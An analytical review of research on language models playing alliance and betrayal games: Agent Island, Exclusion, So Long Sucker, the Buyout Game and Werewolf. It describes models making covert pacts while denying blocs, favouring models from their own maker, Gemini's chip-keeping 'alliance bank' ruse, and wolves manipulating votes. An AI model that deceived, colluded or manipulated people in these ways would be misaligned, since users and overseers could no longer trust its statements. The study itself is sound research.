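In round five, XTFR had to vote against one of the two other remaining players, and it had non-vote pacts with both. It voted against ZJLW, as did PXBB. XTFR's pact with ZJLW had lasted through the previous four votes. XTFR told the jury that it had found ZJLW's last speech slightly weaker than PXBB's, and that voting against a close partner showed it put its standards first.

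The jury chose PXBB. The finalists' voting records differed only in round one, so they can't explain much of that choice. If anything, PXBB had made more promises than the other finalist and probably broken more of them. It reminded the jury that it had admitted to FDDZ and QSZX that it voted against them. Some jurors may have given it credit for candour, though one verdict isn't enough to tell.

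### How players deny being a bloc

PXBB told the others that its non-vote pacts were "guardrails", not a voting bloc. ZJLW claimed to bring votes together "without locking blocs". XTFR called its agreements risk management. Yet PXBB and XTFR voted the same way for four rounds in a row, and ZJLW joined them in round three.

A denial like PXBB's can be accurate early in the game, when non-vote pacts still leave a player several targets, but the choice narrows as players are eliminated. Suppose three players have all promised not to vote against one another. With seven players left, they have four outsiders to choose from, and if each picks one at random, all three will pick the same one about 6% of the time. With five left, they have two outsiders to choose from, and the figure is 25%. With four left, there is only one outsider, so they must all vote against that player or break a promise,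 and their non-vote pacts have the same effect as a joint-vote pact even though nobody agreed to one.

PXBB and XTFR had gone further. In its round-three speech, PXBB said they had agreed to treat a player's focus on policing other players' partnerships as a warning sign. They hadn't publicly agreed on a name, but the description fitted QSZX, who had been asking about PXBB's other pacts. A pact to vote against anyone who matches a description can gather votes as effectively as a pact against a named player. It is also easier to defend in public, because each member can say it is applying a standard.

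This standard also made it risky to object, though staying silent let the pair carry on. QSZX accused them of coordinating, which they had said they would vote against, and XTFR cited the accusation as its reason for voting QSZX out. FDDZ and QSZX would have done better to approach ZJLW, whose vote they needed, than to argue about wording.

The non-vote pacts had exceptions too. XTFR said its promises to ZJLW and PXBB wouldn't cover evasion, contradiction or "chaos". Since XTFR would decide what counted as evasive, it could vote against almost anyone and claim to have kept its word. Such loose exceptions make a pact very hard to break, which makes it difficult for researchers to count broken promises.

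QSZX argued that identical phrases in PXBB's and XTFR's speeches proved coordination. The phrases were weaker evidence than QSZX claimed. Later speakers can read earlier speeches, so XTFR could have copied PXBB, and two players running on similar models might write alike without any contact. PXBB's statement that they had agreed on the warning sign is much better evidence.

The votes support the same conclusion, though less strongly than they seem to. Two players voting at random would match in rounds two, three and four about once in 150 games. Round five adds little evidence, because two finalists will nearly always have voted against the player who came third. However, seven players form 21 pairs, so the chance that at least one pair matches is higher, and a pair that reaches the final is more likely than most to have been on the winning side of earlier votes. Players who judge speeches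 in the same way would also match more often than random voters.

### Limits and replies

Murphy gives the models no reward for winning, and he accepts that they might behave differently if more were at stake. A model playing for a reward might break pacts sooner, or it might take more care to keep the partners and jurors it needs. His proposal listed the effect of money on the players' behaviour as a question for later.

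The proposal also names three ways the project could fail. Models may realise they are in a test and hold back. A model that could manipulate others may choose not to, so a low rating could reflect either inability or restraint. The fixed rules may exclude moves that would be possible in real conflicts. Murphy replies that tests of dangerous abilities commonly have these problems, and that his game gives models unusual freedom to manipulate one another. The first point doesn't make the problems any smaller in this game, but the freedom does help with restraint, since a model has less reason to hold back when the game permits deceit.

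The main limitation for studying alliances is that the pacts come from one game out of 999. That game may be unusual, and its players talked a great deal about standards and consistency. Murphy leaves the question of whether groups of collaborating models emerge to further work, so he hasn't yet measured how often players form pacts or how long they keep them. In a separate set of elimination games, He et al. found that players who publicly called for a vote against someone voted that way themselves 83% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, but this finding doesn't cover private deals.

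Murphy has released the game logs, so other researchers could check whether pacts usually last until no outsiders remain, as XTFR and ZJLW's did, and whether players who accuse others of forming a bloc are usually eliminated soon afterwards. They would need to compare the accusers with other players who were already in danger. QSZX, for example, had received three votes in the round before its accusation and might have been eliminated without making it.

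## Whether models vote for their own maker's models

Murphy also analysed jury votes from hundreds of Agent Island games and found that models favour finalists from their own maker by an average of 8.3 percentage points. This is surprising because the players are anonymous, and jurors are not told which finalist shares their maker.

### The jury votes

Murphy used only finals between models from different makers, since a juror choosing between two OpenAI models can't favour OpenAI. Each juror provides two observations, one for each finalist, which record whether the juror voted for that finalist and whether the juror and finalist share a maker.

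Simply counting how often jurors support their own maker would be misleading, because some makers' finalists are popular with everyone. Murphy therefore fits a regression that gives each maker its own baseline:

P(juror votes for finalist) = baseline of the finalist's maker + β × (1 if they share a maker, 0 if not)

The coefficient β, the same-provider preference, measures how much more likely a finalist is to get a vote from a juror from its own maker than from any other juror. With β at 8.3 percentage points, an OpenAI finalist would get votes from about 69% of OpenAI jurors, compared with a baseline of 61% of other jurors.

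The 95% interval for β runs from 4.7 to 11.8 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The interval allows for jurors in the same game voting alike because they hear the same speeches. Murphy reports 3,601 observations, but two per juror should make an even number. The figure may be the number of jurors instead, since 720 games with five jurors each would give 3,600.

He also estimated the preference for each maker separately, grouping makers with fewer than 50 same-maker observations as "other". The baselines below come from the first regression.

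| Finalist's maker | Baseline share of votes | Extra from same-maker jurors | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 61.1% | +15.7 points | 10.2 to 21.3 |
| Google | 41.0% | +10.4 points | −3.0 to 23.7 |
| xAI | 40.8% | +7.5 points | −2.1 to 17.1 |
| Other | 44.8% | +3.8 points | −6.7 to 14.3 |
| Anthropic | 49.8% | +3.7 points | −1.7 to 9.1 |

Only the OpenAI estimate is clearly above zero. Murphy describes the effect as concentrated among Google, OpenAI and xAI finalists, but the Google and xAI intervals both include zero. Google's interval also includes values higher than OpenAI's estimate, so it is unclear which of the two has the stronger preference. The 12-point gap between OpenAI and Anthropic is better supported, at about three standard errors if the two estimates are treated as independent.

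In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) show that a model's measured preference for its own family depends heavily on the baseline. They had models from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) judge pairs of answers. When they compared each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, Qwen judges seemed to favour Qwen by 16 points, and Yi judges seemed not to favour Yi at all. But the judges as a group rated Qwen's answers highest and Yi's lowest. When they instead compared how different judges treated the same family's answers, Qwen and Yi judges each favoured their own family by 7.6 points.

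Murphy's regression makes the same kind of comparison, but it controls only for the finalist's maker, not for the specific model. OpenAI's models range from GPT-5.5 at the top of his ranking to o4-mini near the bottom. The pool of models changed over time, so GPT-5.5 may have faced more OpenAI jurors than weaker OpenAI finalists did. The regression would then count some of GPT-5.5's skill as favouritism. Comparing jurors within the same final would avoid this problem because they all choose between the same two players.

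The preference would seldom change who wins. One juror's vote decides the game only when the other four split evenly, which happens 37.5% of the time if they vote at random. A single same-maker juror would add about 3 percentage points to a finalist's chance of winning, or about 6 using the OpenAI estimate. OpenAI models filled about a fifth of all seats, so an OpenAI finalist would usually have only one or two OpenAI jurors, too few to explain most of GPT-5.5's lead.

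### Why jurors might favour a relative they can't identify

Models are often bad at recognising their maker's style when asked directly, so jurors might struggle to identify models from the same maker. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), ten models tried to work out which of them had written a text, and did about as well as chance. With 100-word texts, 94% of their guesses named GPT or Claude models, which had written only 40% of the texts. GPT-5 almost never said yes when asked whether a text was its own.

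Other researchers have found that some models can recognize their own writing, at least on some tasks. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) lists several examples, including a chat version of Llama 3 that could do so in a range of tasks, although the base version did poorly.

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) defines self-preference and self-recognition separately, because a model can favour its own text without knowing who wrote it. Similarly, a juror might favour a speech by another model from the same maker without recognising its source, simply because it finds the speech more convincing.

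The results from Awuni and colleagues support this explanation. Their judges never saw their own answers, but on average they gave their family 6.7 points more support than other judges gave it. The judges also found their family's text easier to predict, assigning each token (a word or part of one) about twice the probability. When the researchers added predictability to their regression, the same-family coefficient fell by 61%. This is what one would expect if judges prefer familiar writing, though it doesn't prove that predictability causes the preference. A broader measure of similarity in style and meaning did not predict the preference.

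Newer models show a similar bias. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 as judges, all of which also played Agent Island. Across 7,489 decisions, the judges were modestly more lenient towards answers from their own family, even after adjustment for each judge's strictness and each model's quality. In *M-GATE* (2026), a translation test, judges favoured their own maker's models by a wide margin. Most of that margin was due to better translations, but a small preference remained.

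*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) re-analysed an experiment in which five models chose between descriptions written by people and by models, and found less favouritism. The models tended to prefer model-written text, but each favoured its own by only 1.9 points more than expected (interval −0.8 to 4.6). Only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came from the same company, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether models favour others from their own maker. A preference shared by all models also couldn't explain Murphy's result, because it would raise a maker's baseline without changing β.

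A juror and a finalist from the same maker might also agree about strategy. If OpenAI's models tend to approve of the same kinds of betrayal, for example, an OpenAI juror could prefer an OpenAI finalist regardless of how the finalist words its speech.

Old alliances are another possible cause. Models from the same maker may find each other persuasive in private, form more pacts and vote against each other less often. A juror would then be supporting a former ally. Murphy's regression doesn't account for earlier pacts or votes. But a finalist can also lose votes because of an alliance. XTFR needed jury votes from a group that included ZJLW, the partner it had just voted out.

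### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could show the closing speeches from past finals to new jurors who hadn't played, so that the jurors' own alliances couldn't explain any remaining preference for their own maker's models. An unrelated model could then rewrite both speeches in the same style. If the preference shrank, wording would explain part of it, and any preference that remained would suggest that content also mattered. Żatuchin cites an experiment with ordinary answers in which this kind of rewriting cut self-preference by a third to a half.

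To test recognition, the researchers could ask jurors after the vote to guess who made each finalist. If recognition matters, jurors who guess correctly should show a stronger preference for their own maker's models. But a juror might also guess that a finalist shares its maker because it liked that finalist's speech, so a better test would give some jurors the makers' true names, some false names and others none.

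Researchers could check the role of alliances more easily with the existing logs, which include private conversations. They could test whether models from the same maker form more pacts with each other, and whether β falls once the regression includes each juror's history with the finalists. A fall would need careful interpretation, because if shared taste leads to pacts, adjusting for the pacts would hide part of the effect of taste.

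Some voting games show the players one another's names. In *Game 2a94ddb5*, for example, five models, three of them made by Anthropic, talk and vote on which one survives. In a game like this, a model's preference for its own maker's models could come from the names alone.

### The Exclusion game: labels without relatives

Giving a model a false identity can change its preferences. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), the experimenters told models that they were either ChatGPT or Gemini Flash. When GPT was told it was Gemini Flash, it favoured Gemini over itself, and telling it to be neutral made little difference.

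In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice and colleagues tested whether labels affect group votes. In their Exclusion game, 9, 12 or 25 players must agree on whom to remove. Each round, every player votes against one other player and sends a message to two players of its choice. A player is removed if at least two-thirds of the remaining players, rounded down, vote against it, which is eight votes when twelve players remain.

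The whole group wins if it shrinks to a set size within a set number of rounds. In an evenly divided game of twelve players, the group has 20 rounds to get down to three. Players get no reward for surviving or for protecting their own model family.

The players came from up to five families of open models: Gemma, GPT-OSS, Nemotron, Qwen and GLM. Each family had only one model, so players from the same family were copies of each other. In Agent Island, by contrast, the same model never appears twice in a game.

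The researchers ran 50 games for each combination of group size, family sizes and labels. In some games, the prompt left out the players' families. In others, it listed every player's true family. The researchers also ran games in which they shuffled the family names so that every player had a false one, and games in which they replaced the names with colours such as teal and coral.

To measure influence, Del Giudice and colleagues checked whether players who received a message then voted for the sender's target. They compared this rate within and between families, counting pairs that never made contact as zero. The ratio therefore reflects both whom players write to and whom they follow. The researchers also used an algorithm to find groups of players who agreed with each other, and scored how well these matched the families, from about 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect match. The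 results for evenly divided games of twelve were:

| What players were told | Families used in the comparison | Agreement within families ÷ between families | Match with agreeing groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | True | 1.04 | 0.05 |
| True families | True | 2.98 | 0.62 |
| False families | Announced | 2.49 | 0.58 |
| False families | True | 1.09 | 0.03 |

When players were labelled by model family, they voted in blocs that followed the labels, even when the labels were false. Colour labels divided the players at least as well. When the researchers assigned colours that cut across the true families, the match between voting blocs and colour groups ranged from 0.72 to 0.95 across all group sizes. In one game with false names, a GPT-OSS model that had been told it was Gemma proposed removing a player labelled Gpt, "cutting Gpt from 3 to 2".

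Blocs are a poor way to win this game. With twelve players in four families of three, even two families voting together have only six of the eight votes they need. Groups of twelve won 83% of their games without labels, 58% with false family names and 50% with true ones. For groups of nine, the corresponding rates were 100%, 95% and 89%. Groups of 25 won 8 of 100 games without labels and none with labels.

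Agent Island's jurors lean towards models that really come from their own maker, although nobody tells them which those are, whereas Exclusion's players agree with whoever shares their label and mostly seem to believe the label. When the researchers asked the models which family they belonged to, models without a label named the right one 35% of the time. Models with a false label repeated it 78% of the time and named their true family only 11% of the time.

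The players may not be strongly loyal to their label group. In the first round they have no messages to go on, so labels are almost the only way to tell the other players apart. "Vote against a Gpt" may just be an easy plan to suggest, which would also explain why meaningless colours work. The scores measure agreement on targets, so they don't directly show how often players spare members of their own group.

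The unlabelled games are the closest match to Agent Island, and even copies of the same model didn't form blocs in them. Messages from a model's own family were slightly more predictable to it, but that familiarity wasn't enough to make the models vote together. This counts somewhat against familiarity as the explanation for Murphy's result, but both findings can be true. A juror compares two full speeches and makes one choice, while Exclusion's players exchange short messages and choose among many targets. An 8-point preference might be too weak to produce visible blocs there, and GPT-OSS may not behave like the larger OpenAI models on Murphy's juries.

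## So Long Sucker and the Buyout Game: alliances when betrayal is required or money changes hands

Players in the Elimination Game and Agent Island can trade only votes and words. Players in So Long Sucker can also give each other chips, and players in the Buyout Game can give each other money. A player can therefore offer chips or money in return for help, but a player who accepts them is no more bound to help than one who has only promised to.

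### How So Long Sucker works

In *So Long Sucker* (1964), Hausner, Nash and colleagues published the rules of a four-player game they had devised in 1950. Each player starts with seven chips of one colour. On its turn, a player starts a new pile with a chip or adds one to an existing pile. If the chip lands on another of the same colour, the player who owns that colour captures the pile. That player removes one of the chips from the game, keeps the rest and moves next. Captured chips of other colours are its prisoners. It can play them, destroy them or give them away, but it can't take a gift back.

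After a move without a capture, the player who moved chooses who goes next. It may choose any player, including itself, whose colour isn't in the pile just played on. If all four colours are in the pile, the turn goes to the player whose most recent chip lies furthest down.

A player is eliminated if it gets the turn with no chips left and nobody will give it a prisoner to play. The last survivor wins. Players may make any agreement, but only openly at the table, and there is no penalty for breaking one.

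Early in the game, when players hold only their own colour, they can rarely capture anything without help. If Red puts a red chip on a pile, Red usually has to pass the turn to somebody else, because red is now in that pile. Red can capture the pile only by getting the turn back before anyone covers the chip, and another player decides whether that happens.

*So Long Sucker* (De Carufel and Jerade, 2024) includes an example of this kind of deal. It is Yellow's turn, and Yellow is low on chips. Red wants a pile that has a red chip on top and contains a yellow and a blue chip, so Red offers Yellow the yellow chip in return for the next turn.

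1. Yellow plays a blue prisoner on an empty space and gives the turn to Red, which it may do because the new pile contains no red.
2. Red plays a red chip on the pile it wants and captures it.
3. Red removes the blue chip from the game and gives the yellow one to Yellow.

If the pile held just those three chips before Red's move, Red finishes one chip up and Yellow breaks even. Red could have kept the yellow chip and finished two up, leaving Yellow one down. Yellow can't demand a chip in advance unless Red already has a prisoner, because under the 1964 rules players can't give away chips of their own colour.

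Red still has a reason to pay, since Yellow can't pass it another turn once Yellow is out. In *The Games Game Theorists Play*, Burnett found that eliminating a player is seldom a good idea, because even a very weak ally is more useful than none. He also retells a story in which Nash suddenly betrayed his ally, the artificial intelligence pioneer John McCarthy, and explained that anyone could have seen it coming by backward induction. McCarthy, who was still in the game, spent the rest of it making sure that Nash didn't win. In an elimination game, a partner who is voted out has to wait for the jury vote to take revenge.

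The inventors of So Long Sucker said that breaking an agreement may at some point be to a player's advantage, which is a weaker claim than the one people often make, that the game requires betrayal. Every partnership has to end because only one player can survive, but Red could honor a series of short deals like the one above and still win. A reader of the LessWrong post *So Long Sucker*, which describes an experiment with language models, similarly objected that players could openly offer deals with a stated chance of betrayal, and that skilled players might learn never to lie early in the game or believe anyone late in it.

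### Who won in January 2026

A developer who posts as lout332 ran the experiment, which covered 162 games, 15,736 decisions and 4,768 messages. Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 32B played each other in 146 games, and four copies of Gemini played one another in the other 16. Games with three chips per player lasted about 17 turns, and games with seven lasted about 55.

The main result in *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* is that GPT-OSS won 67% of three-chip games but only 10% of seven-chip games, while Gemini went from 9% to 90%. The developer concludes that Gemini's manipulation pays off more as the game gets longer and more complex. But this comparison mixes two kinds of game. The short-game figures come from games in which the models couldn't talk, and the long-game figures from games in which they could. Apart Research's *Deception Scales*, a summary of the same experiment,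 separates them:

| Model | 3 chips, silent | 3 chips, talking | 7 chips, silent | 7 chips, talking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9% | 35% | 70% | 90% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 67% | 33% | 20% | 10% |
| Kimi K2 | 5% | 16% | 10% | 0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 19% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| Games | 43 | 43 (inferred) | 10 | 10 (inferred) |

The counts for silent games come from *SLS-Bench v1*, the developer's leaderboard. The percentages and the total of 146 games imply the same counts for talking games.

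Gemini won seven of the ten long games without sending a message, so lying in chat can't explain those wins. A player with a one-in-four chance of winning each game would win seven or more in about one of every 300 sets of ten, so Gemini probably plays long games better than these opponents. It won nine of ten games with chat, but a difference at least that large would turn up more than half the time even if talking had no effect.

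Talking seems to have mattered more in the short games, where Gemini rose from 4 wins to 15 and GPT-OSS fell from 29 to 14. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that deception needs a long game to work. The gain doesn't show that Gemini deceived anyone, though, since talking can also help a player make better deals. A later version of *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* uses the figures from silent games for both lengths, which makes the comparison fair, but still credits Gemini's long-game wins to manipulation.

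Another reader of the LessWrong post thought Gemini had faced little competition. The developer replied that a broader tournament would be welcome, but that the cost of running the models was an obstacle.

### How the developer counted deception

The developer counted 237 "gaslighting phrases" from Gemini: "look at the board" (89 times), "obviously" (67), "as promised" (45) and "you're hallucinating" (36). None of these is deceptive in itself. A player who has just kept a promise might say "as promised", and an opponent may really be hallucinating. One reader who tried the game found that Kimi kept mixing up who held which chips and announced eliminations that hadn't happened. The developer agreed that Kimi had trouble keeping track, so some of Gemini's complaints were probably accurate. The developer says that people reviewed the phrases and that Gemini repeatedly used them to dismiss accurate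 objections, but the total doesn't show how often it did so.

The models' private notes, which their opponents couldn't see, are better evidence. The developer found 107 cases in which a note contradicted a public message. In one, Gemini planned to ally with Blue, eliminate Yellow and then betray Blue. It told Yellow that they could both win, which was false because the game has only one winner.

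*Deception Scales* attributes 41 of these cases to Gemini, 38 to Kimi, 19 to Qwen and 9 to GPT-OSS. The last figure can't be right as described, because GPT-OSS wrote no private notes in these games for its messages to contradict. Kimi's total is close to Gemini's, but Kimi won none of the long talking games, so these contradictions are a poor predictor of who wins.

The developer calls GPT-OSS a "bullshitter", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for someone who doesn't care whether what they say is true. The developer argues that GPT-OSS kept no private notes and so had no internal view of the truth to misrepresent. But GPT-OSS is a reasoning model, so it may have planned its moves before replying and not needed separate notes.

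Even an accurate count of deceptive messages would not measure how often agents betray each other. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues placed GPT-5.4 agents in a resource-gathering simulation with prompts that never mentioned deception or strategy. They classed 29% of messages as deceptive when all the agents' goals were aligned and there was no rival to betray, compared with 22% when the goals competed.

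GPT-OSS proposed alliances 156 times and Gemini 23 times, mostly because GPT-OSS talked more. It sent 62% of all messages, and about 5% of its messages proposed an alliance, compared with 4% for the other three models together. *Deception Scales* instead attributes the gap to desperation.

### The alliance bank

Gemini's most striking tactic was what it called an "alliance bank". It offered to hold another player's chips for safekeeping, promised to donate them back once the board was clean, and later announced that the bank had closed. The developer argues that Gemini never technically lied, but the promise was a lie if Gemini never intended to return the chips.

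The scheme exploits the same weakness as Red's deal with Yellow, which is that one side has to act first. Under the 1964 rules, a gift of chips is final, so a player who deposits chips has no right to get them back. The partner risks more than Yellow did, because it also needs those chips to stay in the game. It is unclear how often players fell for this. Gemini mentioned the bank 23 times in games against other models, but several mentions could refer to the same bank.

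When four copies of Gemini played each other, none of them mentioned a bank. They referred 377 times to a "rotation", a plan to take turns fairly, compared with 12 times against other models. The developer infers that Gemini cooperates with equals and exploits weaker players, and points to the copies' even win rates of about 25% each. Those win rates are not evidence of cooperation, because four copies of the same model should win about equally often however they play. The change in language is more interesting, but it has at least one simpler explanation. Copies that write alike may readily accept each other's proposals, so all four could adopt a rotation without judging how strong the others were. Games between Gemini and a different model of similar strength would help show which explanation is right.

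### Games against people

In January and February 2026, the developer let the public play against three models at a time. People won 88% of the 605 games they finished. Gemini won 3.7% of its games, about the average for a model, and the developer concludes that Gemini's deception works on other models but not on people. A simpler explanation is that all these models play badly against people, whether or not they use deception.

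The win rate may also be too high, since people finished only about a tenth of the games they opened. The developer replies that the human had already been eliminated in just 0.7% of the games people abandoned after taking a turn. But nobody had been eliminated yet in 98% of those games, so the players who quit could still have been losing.

The models targeted each other more often than chance would predict, which left a stronger opponent, the person, in the game. When a model captured a pile and removed a chip, it chose another model's chip 86% of the time and the person's 14%. Random choice among two models and one person would give 67% and 33%.

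Qwen had the best win rate against people among the four original models, at 9.4%, and the developer suggests that people left it alone. People aimed 51% of their removals at Kimi and only 4% at Qwen. Most of that gap reflects how often each model played, since Kimi filled about 55% of the models' seats in the line-ups the developer lists and Qwen filled about 6%.

The developer calls the current rankings "not rigorous" and plans a second version in which every model faces the same three opponents for at least 20 games in each setting. It will also count promises, trades and broken deals. The 14 pilot games with Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 55 promises and 39 trades each. Checking how many of those promises the players kept would measure loyalty much more directly than counting phrases.

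### What a payment adds in the Buyout Game

In the Buyout Game (2026), also by lechmazur, eight models start with unequal balances, send each other money privately and vote publicly to eliminate players. The game ends with a buyout.

A payment is stronger evidence of the payer's intentions than a promise. A player can promise the same place in the final to three rivals, but it can't give all three the same money. The payment is much weaker evidence of what the recipient will do, because a player paid in advance keeps the money even if it votes the other way.

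Votes in the Buyout Game are public, so a player buying a vote can check it before paying. The seller therefore has to trust the buyer to pay. In the Elimination Game, where votes are secret, the risk would fall on the buyer, who couldn't be sure of having received the vote. The other players in the Buyout Game see how everyone voted but not who paid whom, so they can't easily tell a bought vote from a sincere one.

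When balances are unequal, richer players can spend more on votes, and they may not need to buy many. If a plurality is enough to eliminate someone, a buyer in a group of eight can usually remove a target with two bought votes and their own, as long as the others don't coordinate.

Regular payments can keep a partner loyal for a while, but the incentive weakens as the game goes on. Suppose a player earns 5 coins for each vote it casts as agreed, and a rival offers it 12 coins for a single betrayal that would end the arrangement. The player should refuse with three votes left, when staying loyal is worth 15 coins, but accept with two left, when it is worth only 10. Paid pacts held together only by money should therefore break late in the game, as unpaid ones should, unless the buyer raises its payments.

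To find out whether paid partners stay loyal, a researcher would need to match each payment to the agreement behind it and to the recipient's next vote, because a ranking of winners doesn't show who kept their agreements. Payments for a vote against a named target would be a better test than payments for safety, because early in the game a player voting at random would seldom pick that target. Players may also prefer to pay partners they already trust, which would make payments look more effective than they are. A researcher could measure how much of the loyalty depends on the money by blocking some transfers at random and telling both players each time.

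## Werewolf and The Traitors: a secret team inside a voting majority

A player in the Buyout Game has to pay for help and can lose a partner to a higher bid. In Werewolf, the rules give each wolf a partner at the start, and neither has a reason to change sides because they win or lose together. But they have to keep their partnership secret. If they vote together and defend each other, they gain influence that day but leave a record that the village can use against them later.

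### Two votes out of five

He and colleagues use a six-player version of Werewolf, also called Mafia, with two wolves. The four players on the village side include a Seer, who inspects one player each night, and a Witch, who has one potion that saves the wolves' victim and one that kills a player. As usual, the wolves kill at night, everyone votes by day, and the wolves win once they make up at least half of the surviving players.

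Suppose the wolves kill a villager on the first night. They then hold two of the five remaining votes, and one villager who joins them gives them a majority. They may not even need that villager, because the player with the most votes leaves. If both wolves vote against the same villager, the result depends on the other three votes:

| How the three villagers vote | Result |
|---|---|
| All three against the same wolf | The wolf leaves, 3 votes to 2 |
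| Two against the same wolf, one against a player nobody else chose | A tie, 2 votes to 2 |
| Each against a different player, none of them the wolves' target | The wolves' target leaves with 2 votes |
| At least one against the wolves' target | The wolves' target leaves with 3 or 4 votes |

The village can beat two coordinated wolves outright only if all three villagers vote for the same wolf. If the villagers voted at random and a coin toss settled ties, a villager would leave 86% of the time, compared with 60% if all five players drew lots. The wolves gain the extra 26 percentage points by agreeing on a name, without persuading anybody.

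A wrong elimination at this stage leaves two wolves and two villagers, and the wolves win under He and colleagues' rule. A correct one leaves one wolf and three villagers, or two villagers after the next night, and the village then has to vote out the second wolf. Leaving the potions aside, a village that chose whom to eliminate at random would win 13% of its games.

### Foaster's 2025 ranking

Foaster.ai, a French start-up, had seven models play 210 games of Werewolf in 2025, ten for each pair. In each game, one model played both wolves and its opponent played the whole village. The Decoder reports that GPT-5 won 96.7% of its games, which works out at 58 of 60. GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's open model, came last with nine wins.

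The design builds on Werewolf Arena, a 2024 benchmark by Google researchers that mostly set models against others from their own family. Foaster added an election before the first night, in which the players choose a mayor who breaks ties in the daytime votes and names a successor if eliminated. The election gives players speeches and a first set of votes to argue about on the first day, when they otherwise had almost nothing to discuss.

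Foaster rates each model separately as wolf and as villager, and the overall rating is the average of the two.

| Model | Overall | As wolf | As villager | Manipulation rate, day 1 | Day 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1,492 | 1,508 | 1,476 | 93% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,261 | 1,163 | 1,360 | 60% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,188 | 1,103 | 1,273 | 50% | 32% |
| Qwen3-235B | 1,176 | 1,077 | 1,274 | 40% | 32% |
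| GPT-5-mini | 1,173 | 1,107 | 1,239 | 41% | 33% |
| Kimi-K2 | 1,130 | 1,168 | 1,091 | 53% | 30% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 980 | 931 | 1,030 | 14% | 0% |

Five of the seven models rated higher as villagers than as wolves. The average villager rating was about 100 points above the average wolf rating, which suggests that the rules favoured the village. Kimi-K2 placed sixth, but it was the second-best wolf and the second-worst villager.

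When a model plays the wolves, its manipulation rate is the share of day votes that eliminate a villager, whether or not the wolves caused the mistake. A village voting at random would eliminate a villager 60% of the time with five players left, or 67% if the Witch had saved the first victim. Gemini 2.5 Pro's first-day rate of 60% is no better than chance, and the models below it did worse than chance. GPT-5 is the only model whose first-day rate shows that its wolves steered the vote. Its lead is too large to be luck, even though each model played the wolves in only about 30 games.

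The voting arithmetic suggests that GPT-5's second day is less remarkable than its first, although Foaster considers it more remarkable because the village by then has the Seer's findings and a day of votes to work with. Foaster's published games continue when two wolves face two villagers, so a village that gets its first vote wrong can still reach a second day if the Witch has saved someone. The village then usually has two votes against the wolves' two. If one of the wolves is mayor, the pair can't lose that vote, and Foaster found that GPT-5 almost always won the mayoral election.

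The other models lost a wolf on the first day more often, so they more often began the second day with one vote instead of two. The Decoder reports the researchers' explanation that deception gets harder as information builds up. That may be true, but some of the fall would have happened anyway because fewer wolves were left to vote.

### How pairs of wolves divide the work

Foaster published extracts from its games along with the players' private reasoning. Like lechmazur's quotations, these hand-picked extracts don't show how common a tactic is.

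Wolves can first give themselves away in the election for mayor. In one game, a wolf called Frank ran while his partner Katia stayed out. She reasoned privately that two wolf candidates would split their votes and look power-hungry, and that she could support Frank later. In less capable pairs, both wolves ran. When Gemini 2.5 Flash played the wolves, typically one ran and both voted for that candidate. If nobody else did, the village had a suspicious pair to investigate before anyone had died.

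Grok 4, which Foaster tested later, lost a game this way. A village of Qwen3 players noticed that the wolf Charlie had received only two votes for mayor, his own and Diana's, and that the pair kept defending each other. They voted Charlie out, and the Witch poisoned Diana that night.

A wolf who wins the election can influence the vote by announcing in advance how it will break a tie. Diana, a GPT-5 wolf in another game, told the village that only Charlie and Jules were candidates for elimination, and that she would vote against Charlie and break any tie against him. Anyone who wanted to save Charlie needed a clear majority for somebody else. Charlie, a villager, was eliminated that day. Diana had also steered the vote away from two players who had revealed special roles, because she planned to have the wolves kill one of them that night.

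Villagers can do the same. With two wolves and two villagers left, Iris, a GPT-5 villager and the mayor, announced that she would break any tie against Diana, a wolf. The village eliminated Diana. Without the tie-break, the two villagers could at best have tied the vote.

Some pairs also used the night to plan the next day's argument. The GPT-5 wolves Grace and Nina decided to kill Oscar rather than Mona, because Mona was the only player who hadn't voted for Grace as mayor and her death would have looked like revenge. They also planned for Nina to cast suspicion on Bob so that he would clash with Jules, and to defend Mona so that Nina would seem like a villager. Bob did press Jules for evidence the next day. Foaster treats this as a correct forecast, but Bob also questioned Mona, and two talkative players in such a small group may well clash without being provoked by the wolves.

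A wolf can also turn suspicion of blocs against the village. Liam, a wolf played by Gemini 2.5 Pro, made a suspicious suggestion, and three villagers criticised it in nearly the same words. His fellow wolf Grace ignored the criticism and called the three "a suspicious bloc". The village voted out one of them, the Seer. As in Agent Island, similar wording was weak evidence of a secret team, since players who notice the same mistake will sound alike.

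Real wolves did give themselves away by sounding alike, though. Two GPT-OSS wolves under suspicion gave almost the same defence, blaming the Witch for saving the mayor, and a villager said the two had "read the same script". They could have agreed on different arguments in their private night chat, but didn't.

### Sacrificing a partner

Players call it "bussing" when a wolf votes against its own partner to look innocent. In one Foaster game, the Gemini 2.5 Flash wolf Grace saw that the village was about to eliminate her partner Oscar. She reasoned that her vote couldn't save him and that voting with the majority would protect her, so she voted against him. In a game between other models, the Kimi-K2 wolves Mona and Grace voted against each other. Mona expected to be eliminated anyway and hoped the village would doubt that the two were partners.

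According to Foaster, a newer version of Kimi-K2 went further and regularly joined or led the attack on its fellow wolf once the village had turned on that player. A player who helps eliminate a wolf gains trust that is useful in later votes.

A wolf who votes to eliminate a partner is less likely to fool players who expect the tactic. In one game where Grok 4 played the village, the wolf Oscar had voted to eliminate his partner Eve. Frank, the Witch, still suspected Oscar, partly because the two wolves had voted for each other in the mayoral election. Frank poisoned Oscar and won the game. The earlier mayoral votes were stronger evidence than the elimination vote because neither wolf was in danger when they cast them.

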